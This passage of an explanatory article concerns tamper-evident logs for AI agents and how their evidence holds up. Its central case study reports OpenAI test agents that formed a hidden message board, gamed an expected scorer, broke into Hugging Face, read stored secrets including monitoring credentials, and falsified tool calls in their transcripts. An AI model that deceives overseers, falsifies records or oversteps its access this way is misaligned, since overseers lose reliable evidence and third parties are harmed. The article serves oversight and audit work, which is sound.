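# Independent evidence of what AI systems do: separate administration, key custody and public ledgers

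## What a log can prove, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, send web requests and change databases. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, normally keeps a log of what the agent did, and this log is often the main evidence of how something went wrong. Independent evidence is a record that someone outside the operator can check without relying on the operator's word. Most of the techniques are older than AI agents. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta showed how to timestamp a digital document in 1991, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described how to protect a computer's audit log in 1999, and several papers from 2026 adapt such work to AI.

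An invented example shows what this kind of record has to withstand. A software company runs a maintenance agent for a client. The agent deletes the client's order database, and the company's log has three entries about the deletion.

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | The client's engineer asks the agent to clear out old test data |
| 2 | 09:14:31 | The agent sends the command that deletes the database "orders". Approval: none |
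| 3 | 09:14:33 | The database server confirms the deletion |

The dispute will depend on the last word of entry two. The client carries much of the blame if its engineer approved the deletion, but if nobody did, the company's agent acted on its own. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) starts with an imagined inquiry into the same kind of accident. The inquiry has to establish which command ran, which guardrail (an automatic rule that can block an action) evaluated it, and whether a human approved it.

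### Who keeps the log, and who might change it

The operator runs the agent. The recorder is the component that captures an event and writes the entry. The custodian stores the entries and controls who may change or delete them. The verifier is whoever checks the log afterwards, such as the client, an auditor or an expert for a court. Usually the operator is also the recorder and custodian, and sometimes the only verifier.

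For agents, the recorder is usually the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the running software. None did. Three had a log that accepts new entries but no changes, but the same software wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model read the source code, so the results call for some care, but a second vendor's model checked all sixteen, agreed on fifteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified.

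How much protection a log needs depends on who wants to alter it. An outside intruder may get into the store and edit files, typically to hide the break-in. A misbehaving agent is already inside. It works through the very harness that records it, so it may be able to influence what the harness writes in the first place. This has happened: Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, recounts that after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. (A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.)

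The operator owns the machines and the passwords, and in the deletion case it may owe the client a great deal of money if entry two stays as it is. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that the usual monitoring tools for agents are designed on the assumption that a single party produces the log, reads it and can change it. That is fine for debugging, but it doesn't help a client who suspects that party.

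### Digests, signatures and chains

A hash function computes a digest, which is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common choice in these designs, turns any input, whether a word or a whole disk, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. There is also no known practical way to recover the data from a digest, so an outsider can hold the digest of a confidential log without being able to read it.

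Two programs may record the same event with its fields in a different order, and the digests will then differ even though the content is the same. Brömme therefore has the recorder convert each event into one fixed format before hashing it.

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Producing a valid signature requires the private key, but anyone can check one with the public key. Some logs instead use a keyed digest, which uses the same secret to produce and check the digest. Anyone who can check such a log can therefore also forge it, so a keyed digest is persuasive only to people who trust everyone holding the secret.

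In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the one before. *QCIVET* (2026), a design for checking quantum-computing pipelines, uses the standard formula, which with e for the content of an entry reads

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a public starting value. The last digest in the chain, called the head, depends on every entry before it. A real digest has 64 characters, but this example uses four invented characters for each. The deletion log's digests are 7c1e, a94b and 05d2, and the company signs the head, 05d2.

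To check the log, a verifier starts from h_0, recomputes each digest in order and compares it with the stored one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that runs on a separate machine and decides what an agent may do, runs this check over its own records. It reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry, or an entry whose content no longer matches its digest.

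### How a rewritten log passes the check

Suppose an intruder changes entry two to read "Approval: client's engineer" and leaves the rest alone. The verifier detects the edit because the recomputed digest of entry two is 3f80, while the stored digest is a94b. A more careful intruder also recomputes the digests that follow, producing a consistent chain of 7c1e, 3f80, e617. But the company's signature covers the original digest, 05d2, and the intruder doesn't have the private key needed to sign e617.

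The company could make the same edit. It controls the store, so it can replace the entries, and it holds the key, so it can sign the new head.

| | Original log | After the company's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in entry 2 | none | client's engineer |
| Digest of entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Digest of entry 2 | a94b | 3f80 |
| Digest of entry 3 (head) | 05d2 | e617 |
| Company's signature | valid, over 05d2 | valid, over e617 |
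| Verifier's result | passes | passes |

Closer inspection of the edited log cannot reveal the edit, because the log is byte for byte identical to the one an honest company would have produced if the engineer had approved.

The value of a claim of perfect tamper detection therefore depends on who held the key in the test. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with a keyed, chained log of ten entries, using five methods 100 times each. The check caught all 500. In the most sophisticated method, the attacker forged one entry's keyed digest and copied it into the next entry so that the chain would look intact. This failed because the attacker did not know the key. The result is good evidence that the check catches intruders, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch an operator, who knows the key.

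*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI-designed genetic work, acknowledges that one administration controls both its log and the program that verifies the log, and that whoever has that control can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. It also describes a simpler trick, cutting off the end of the log. If the company drops entries two and three and signs 7c1e, the remaining entry still forms a valid chain, because any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself valid. A verifier can detect the cut only by knowing from another source how many entries there should be and what the head was.

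Some designs have the recorder replace its key after each entry and destroy the old one, so that someone who steals the current key cannot re-sign earlier entries. This does not protect against an operator who has kept copies of the old keys.

### One digest in other hands

In a second version of this case, the only change is that the company's software sends the client the signed head of the log every hour. At ten o'clock that morning, before anybody has noticed that the database is gone, it sends 05d2. In the afternoon, the company edits entry two. When the client's expert later recomputes the chain from the log that the company hands over, the result is e617, not 05d2.

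That mismatch shows that the log changed after ten o'clock. The company cannot reword its forged entry to make the chain produce 05d2 again, because it would have to find two inputs with the same digest. It would also have trouble claiming that the client made up 05d2, because the company signed it. The client now holds two heads for the same three entries, and only someone with the company's key could have signed both.

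Anchoring means publishing a digest where the operator cannot alter it, such as on a public blockchain, in a public log or with a timestamping service. *QCIVET*, *aiAuthZ* and *BioFirewall* concern quite different systems, but all three rely on an outside anchor to expose a complete rewrite of the log. Where the digest is kept matters more than how the storage works. Brömme points out that if the operator runs its own append-only log, a verifier still has to trust the operator.

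A client that holds only the digest 05d2 cannot tell which entry changed. If it had also received 7c1e and a94b, it could place the edit at entry two, where the digests first differ. Nobody can recover the original wording from a digest, but if an old backup turns up reading "Approval: none", anyone can hash it and see whether the chain ends in 05d2. A complete copy held by an outside party would show both which entry changed and what it originally said, but it would take more storage and reduce confidentiality.

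An outside digest can reveal only edits made after it is handed over, so the company can change a record undetected between an event and the next handover. If the company had made its edit at 9.50, the client would have received e617 at ten, and the false log would have passed every later check.

The company could also give one head to the client and a different one to a regulator. This is called equivocation. To catch it, the outsiders have to compare the heads they received or rely on a public log with proofs that each version extends the last.

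### Proving that one entry is in the log

A chain is awkward when the log is long, because a verifier tying entry two to the head needs the content, or at least the digest, of every later entry, and a busy agent can produce thousands in a day. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. *PDFS* (2018), a design for supplying outside data to programs on a blockchain, describes it as a binary tree. Each leaf carries the digest of one entry, and each node above carries the digest of its two children joined together. The single digest at the top, the Merkle root, depends on all the entries.

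Say the agent goes on working and the log reaches eight entries. The company hashes them to get d1 to d8, then hashes these in pairs to get d12, d34, d56 and d78, then hashes those in pairs to get d1234 and d5678, and hashes these two to get the root. It sends the root to the client. Later it wants to show that entry two was in the batch without disclosing the other seven entries, so it hands over entry two and three digests: d1, d34 and d5678. The client's expert then takes these steps:

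1. Hash entry two to get d2.
2. Join d1 and d2, and hash them to get d12.
3. Join d12 and d34, and hash them to get d1234.
4. Join d1234 and d5678, hash them, and compare the result with the root that the client already holds.

If the values match, entry two was under that root with exactly that wording. The three digests are an inclusion proof. Each is the sibling of a node on the path from the entry to the root, and a log of eight entries needs three digests because that path has three steps. Doubling the log adds one step, so a log of about a million entries needs twenty digests. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed a log on this principle in 2009, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) builds on it for small devices, where short proofs are especially useful.

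Someone other than the operator must hold the root, just as with the head of a chain, because an operator who can replace the root can build a new tree to match. An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the tree, so no proof fails if the recorder never wrote an entry.

### Five claims that a valid log may or may not support

People may take the claim that a log "verifies" to mean that the record is unchanged, that it existed by a certain time, that a given party signed it, that it is complete, or that it describes what happened. Cryptography can provide good evidence for the first three, under certain conditions.

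A log can show that a record is unchanged since somebody fixed its digest, provided the person under suspicion could not replace that digest. It can also show that the record existed by a certain time if an outsider had received the digest by then. That time is only the latest possible date for the record, and as Brömme notes, it need not be when the underlying event took place. The company could have typed all three entries at 9.59 and sent the head at ten, and the "09:14:31" in entry two is a field the company filled in, like any other.

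A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed. Whether the signer was the company, a thief or the agent itself depends on key custody, meaning who controls the key and can use it.

What a log can prove also depends on whether its signature scheme is sound, which became a concern in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards cover newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

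The US National Security Agency has urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from its wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Two very common signature schemes, Ed25519 and ECDSA on the curve P-256, use such curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger keys and the new advisory would probably list the same choices with or without a new attack.

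The public wording does not settle which of them is right. Waiting for the answer would be unwise for records that may have to hold up in court ten years from now. Once a signature scheme is broken, outsiders can forge the operator's signature, and the operator can plausibly disown a genuine one. A digest published before then remains useful as evidence because it relies only on the hash function, and Brömme notes that NIST still approves the family that includes SHA-256.

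Completeness, which means that the record contains every event it should, is a different problem. Financial auditors already distinguish it from occurrence, which means that the recorded events took place, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. In an example invented for teaching, a firm's agent keeps a signed and chained log that shows three outgoing emails with attachments. The log verifies, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must go through, shows four.

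Zhao also proves that no amount of signing would have helped. Applied to the deleted database, the proof has two cases. In one, the agent does exactly what the three entries describe. In the other, it also deletes the backups, and the recorder leaves that out. The entries, the signatures and the head held by the client are the same in both cases. A rule that uses only those inputs must return the same result for both, so it can never soundly return "complete".

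A claim is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated deletion refutes the claim "a person approved every deletion" if it is missing from a complete list of approvals. Supporting the claim requires a record, written by someone else, that would have shown any unapproved deletion.

Capture authenticity means that an entry describes what really happened when the recorder wrote it. To test what a chain contributes to this, Dai and colleagues added one to a coding harness and made the harness write false records as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified on all 28. The test covered only one harness doing single-turn tasks, but the result follows from how a chain works, so a larger test would hardly change it. They also ran the widely used harness SWE-agent as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, it saved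 records that looked orderly and complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside record. In a test using 115 records and carefully altered copies of them, one AI examiner flagged 49 per cent of the copies as altered, along with 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human annotators, deciding by majority of three, flagged 37 per cent of the copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

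Dai and colleagues detected altered records by having a process outside the harness keep its own log of all the harness's traffic with the model, every program it started and every file it changed. They compared this log with the harness's record in both directions. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Detection depended on where the outside process logged activity. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one both in its record and in what it sent the model, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The separate log of finished programs still held the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

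Whether a log is independent depends on who is under suspicion. Zhao's mail gateway may belong to another team in the same firm, which is good enough if the suspects are the agent and the people who run it. If the suspect is the firm itself, the gateway's log is not independent, because the firm controls it. Dai and colleagues likewise assume an honest operator for their ledger. To get past that assumption, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which the operator could not have changed, and found every one identical to the ledger. Administrative separation means that those who run the recorded system have no power over the recorder or the store. This separation, more than any algorithm, determines whether a second record can serve as evidence against an operator.

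Some chips can help by signing a statement of which software is running (remote attestation), but a recorder whose software is known may still not record everything. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues protects the entries it receives, but they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals and promise nothing about the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine.

### What to ask of any arrangement

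Five questions bring out what a given record is worth, and to whom. The deletion case supplies sample answers.

- Who captures the events? The company's harness wrote "Approval: none", and could have written something else at the time. An approval system that the client ran would have held its own record of whether the engineer agreed.
- Who administers the store? Whoever can replace entry two can also recompute everything after it.
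- Who holds the signing keys? If the company does, its signature binds it to what it has already handed over, and leaves it free to sign a different version of anything it has not.
- Who outside holds a copy or a digest, and since when? The client had 05d2 from ten o'clock, which was early enough by a few hours.
- Who could notice a missing entry? If another firm hosts the database, its server log would show the deletion whatever the company wrote. Had the agent instead deleted a file on the company's own machine, possibly nobody could.

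## OpenAI's agent transcripts after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, but outsiders depend almost entirely on OpenAI's logs to learn what the agents did beforehand, what they wrote to one another and what they were trying to achieve.

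The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that may be impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to its technical report of August 2026. Some agents discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them all with software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack reached the company's production systems on 11 July and ended two days later.

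Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They did not know that OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, which were the main evidence about the attack.

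### Six days with OpenAI's data

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dates from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, or the quality of its own investigation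 and planned remedies.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which OpenAI said it had made on 20 July, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The message board copy held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to supply. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

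Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one.

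OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

One of the acknowledged redactions makes it harder to check how complete the evidence was. An agent's container, the closed software environment in which it works, sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of its transcript. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased the record of 7.5 per cent of the agents' running time after they found the board. They thought this overstated the loss of actual activity, and settled on 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure, so outsiders cannot judge them.

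### Checking the transcripts against the board

The investigators' best test of whether the transcripts were complete was to check them against the messages on the board. Every message had an author, so a complete set of transcripts should include a recorded action matching each one.

The test showed before the final visit that transcripts were missing. The investigators then had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out fragments of files. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched further and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced only a quarter of them, so the selected transcripts had missed most of the attack.

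OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a much simpler selection rule this time, including every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages and searched again. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not to a particular action, leaving one unexplained. Some of the six clearly could not be traced further because the records were incomplete. One transcript stopped about three and a half hours before the message appeared, and in other cases a reset had erased the relevant activity.

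METR concludes from this that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of it. Most transcripts are at least slightly incomplete. A result of 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 per cent, so the estimate of a bit over 90 per cent is reasonable but not precise.

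The same reasoning applies as in Zhao's mail gateway example. Here it guards against the agents and against honest mistakes in OpenAI's selection. It is weaker against OpenAI itself, because OpenAI held both records. To hide an agent, a company would have to withhold its transcript, delete its messages from the board, and remove those messages from the transcripts of every agent that had read them. That would be a lot of work in a few weeks, and the investigators saw no sign of it, but they could not rule it out.

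The table separates what the investigators could test from what they had to accept.

| Point | Basis | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts include nearly all the agents that used the board | Message tracing | 99 of 100 sampled messages led to an agent |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's word | The investigators noticed no redaction |
| The copy of the board holds at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through the software server | OpenAI's estimate | Consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not look into it carefully |
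| No critical step is missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word | None |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July | OpenAI's word | Hugging Face reports cutting off access that day, and the transcripts agree |

When agents gained administrator access to the software server on 26 June, they were already using an earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from that time and none of the board's messages between then and 6 July. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased the old messages. But OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage when taking the server offline. If that storage is intact, outsiders could still examine the earlier board.

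Another doubt about the later board is that the agents had a chance to alter it before OpenAI copied it. According to OpenAI, the agents forged administrator credentials for the software server on 13 July and took control of the cluster of machines hosting it on 19 July, the day before the copy. METR found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages, but none that had succeeded. It thinks serious alteration is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to attempt it, but it had no transcripts from the 19 July break-in and cannot rule it out. Hourly anchoring would have shown whether the older messages had been altered.

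### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from the steps at which an agent received the current time, for example in a web server's reply, and spread the other steps evenly between these. If an agent received 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 200, the method puts step 150 at 14:05, however long each step really took.

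They tested this in about 139,000 cases by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, with 99.8 per cent of the estimates within five minutes of the known time. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to come in clusters, and they provide little evidence of how well it works over long stretches without any.

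OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For the ten that were fixed points, the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. For the ten that fell between fixed points, their estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is a useful check on the method, but 20 actions is a tiny sample from more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the exact times came from the operator.

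Errors of this size hardly matter for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but they do when the order of two events is in dispute. For example, METR could not tell whether three agents had falsified tool calls before the first widely copied attempt or whether its timestamps were wrong. In the invented case of the deleted database, an error of a few minutes would be enough to make an approval given after the command appear to come before it. A recorder that logged the time of each action would have avoided the problem with almost no extra work.

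### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool calls that an agent falsified, so the transcript differs from what actually ran.

All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some falsified calls that the investigators knew about from other work. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering, and the investigators discovered it only on their third visit.

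Larger deceptions could have gone unnoticed, since a really successful one might leave no trace in the transcript. METR thinks this unlikely, because there is a wide gap between the crude tests it saw and tampering that hides itself, and it would expect to find some attempts in between. It also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, which is some evidence against one because these agents shared their advances eagerly. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for such announcements, and they relied on Sol for most of the reading.

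The agents also aimed to remove existing entries. They often edited log files that they could reach, but the investigators' transcripts did not come from those files. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the transcripts the investigators used, so the stored record seems to have stayed as the recorder wrote it. Capture authenticity failed because some entries were false from the start. A hash chain would not have helped, as the test by Dai and colleagues showed.

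It did help that the transcripts contained the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. METR found no evidence that agents tried to manipulate the record of their reasoning to fool the scorer, and is not sure why they didn't. An agent would falsify a tool call and then remark, a line or two later, that the test had worked. The investigators were lucky that the agents were so open. Future agents may be less so, particularly if they expect someone to read their reasoning.

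OpenAI gives a more reassuring account. It acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI handed over, and it is unclear whether both accounts can be true.

They can if the graders and monitors read a separate log that the agents' changes did not reach, but OpenAI does not describe one. METR guesses that if OpenAI had run a scorer to check how agents got their flags, the scorer would have read transcripts like those the investigators received. This counts against there being a separate log.

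They can also both be true if OpenAI had not observed these 96 cases, but the dates make that hard to believe. The investigators found the falsified calls on 15 and 16 August and sent OpenAI a revised draft on 19 August. OpenAI commented on the draft twice before the two organisations published their reports on 26 August.

By "affected", OpenAI most plausibly means only that no agent altered a log after it was written, which is consistent with METR's findings. But a reader would naturally take the sentence to mean that graders and monitors saw what really happened. If the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as METR, some of what they saw was false. OpenAI could clear this up by stating which log its monitors read and where it captures the results of tool calls. METR could not pursue the point because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check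 the report's claims.

### What Hugging Face's own records added

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had warnings of its own. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had a record of the behaviour nearly two weeks before the attack, but no one acted on it.

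On 20 July, while investigating an alert from the previous day, OpenAI found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's software server and the same account at the third company. These matches between systems run by different organisations are much better evidence than either company's log alone.

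Hugging Face could also measure the attack from its own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR relied on the timelines of Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's report of 29 July contains lines of code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's is almost entirely text, with a technical timeline at the end.

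These records are independent of the agents' operator, OpenAI, because it does not administer Hugging Face's servers. They are less clearly independent of the agents, which may have been able to reach some of the logs. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrative and host-level access across several clusters. It does not mention any tampering with the logs.

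Hugging Face's records also cover only activity on its own systems. They can show that a request arrived and what it did, but not what the agent was thinking or which other agents had helped it. For that, the investigators had only OpenAI's transcripts. If the services that agents call signed a receipt for each request, investigators could check individual requests in the transcripts, but the operator would still be the only source for the reasoning behind them.

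### Was the access good enough?

On 28 July, one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation should involve. The Decoder summarises the proposals, which went well beyond what the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
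| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps, for part of the incident |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| An assessment of whether the planned remedies would work | Nothing, because remedies were out of scope |

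METR said in July that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Six days left time for only a narrower investigation.

The more serious criticism is that OpenAI had too much control for the result to count as independent. It was the company under investigation, and it set the dates, supplied the evidence, commented on the drafts and could redact them. It can also decide whether to invite anyone next time. METR's investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

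METR nevertheless considers the exercise an "excellent precedent", pointing out that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available during a busy period and invited the investigators back twice. After the first visit, the investigators could draw no confident conclusions. After the second, they still had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. On the third, they obtained a nearly complete set and discovered the false entries. OpenAI also let the finding about false entries stand, even though it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report.

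Both views have merit because they concern different questions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The investigators tested its completeness with a method that had already exposed one inadequate dataset, and they were open about what remained uncertain. But the investigation provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. It cannot show whether the company should have acted on the warning of 27 June, or whether its remedies will work.

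Another weakness of this precedent is that every improvement needed OpenAI's consent. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if the report made the gaps clear. OpenAI took that option, saying that collecting the data would take substantial extra time. Nine days later, after its own tests showed how much was missing, it offered a fuller set. A less cooperative company could have stopped at 285 transcripts, leaving the public with a report based on roughly a quarter of the attack.

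### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI says it is separating the research network more strictly from the internet, running risky model code in stronger isolation, testing its own defences more often and training models to behave better. It is also extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

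The plan contains no specific commitment on the integrity of the logs. OpenAI does not propose to sign transcripts, record the time of every action, preserve activity when a container resets, or give an outside party copies or digests. It also does not mention changing who administers the transcripts. Better isolation should make it harder for an agent to interfere with the recorder, but it would not let an outsider verify the transcripts.

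The omission also matters for the monitoring that OpenAI is counting on. The monitors examine a model's reasoning and tool actions, but some of these agents learned to falsify tool calls. A monitor has a good chance of noticing deceptions that agents describe in their reasoning, but if agents stop describing them, the monitor will need a reliable record of what ran.

The plan's closest equivalent to a second record is a set of additional sensors on the host machines, meant to detect suspicious behaviour from outside an agent's container. They could serve the same purpose as the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues built, provided that the agents cannot access them. Such access is a realistic concern because the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

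## The Post Office Horizon records in the English courts

OpenAI let outsiders examine its transcripts and supplied more when they found gaps. Sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices in Britain, had much less help when they disputed the records of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The system turned out to be faulty, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

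A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court ruled on the Horizon computer system in December 2019. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the judge, Fraser (2019), answered fifteen agreed questions about what Horizon recorded, who could change it and how far anyone could rely on it.

### From the counter to a criminal charge

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000 and moved to an online version in 2010. Branch staff entered every stamp sale, bill payment and cash delivery into the system. Every four or five weeks, the branch had to balance its account. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, starting with the amounts at the beginning of the period and applying every change it had recorded since. The sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the result. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

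From 2005, a sub-postmaster had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 straight away, but could ask the Post Office for time to pay a larger one. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure. Its chief architect confirmed in court that this was deliberate.

Fujitsu ran Horizon under contract, so it both made and kept the records. The Post Office demanded the missing money from sub-postmasters and, in many cases, prosecuted them. This formal administrative separation between prosecutor and system operator did little for the sub-postmasters, whose defence was that Fujitsu's software was at fault. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to say whether a bug had caused a shortfall. One sub-postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, said that the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation. According to a passage from an earlier judgment in the Post Office Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the investigation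 seems to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

### Bugs and hidden access

The two sides' computing experts agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The sub-postmasters' expert later lowered the upper figure to 21, while the Post Office's expert accepted 12. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one bug "has been around for years". Fraser found that the original system was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of the 2010 version was questionable. He considered the version in use since 2017 far better. For the earlier versions, he found a material risk that Horizon had caused any given shortfall.

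Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's account without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. A former Fujitsu employee, Mr Roll, revealed this in his evidence. By the time Fujitsu's own witnesses testified, they accepted that he was right, and the chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu had tried to hide these powers from the court until shortly before the trial. Fraser thought Fujitsu might not have told even the Post Office everything.

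One type of account let staff do almost anything. Fujitsu's whole support team had this access for many years, although internal documents recorded that they should not have it. The sub-postmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses between 2009 and 2019, or about one every working day.

Many of the 2,175 uses may have been ordinary maintenance rather than changes to branch accounts. Nobody could tell, because Fujitsu kept no logs of these privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone signed on and off. Even the later logs were of little use. Fujitsu kept separate records of planned changes, but it wrote a fair number of them afterwards, and the person who raised a change was often also meant to monitor it. Finding no sign of tampering in these records is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

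### The audit store

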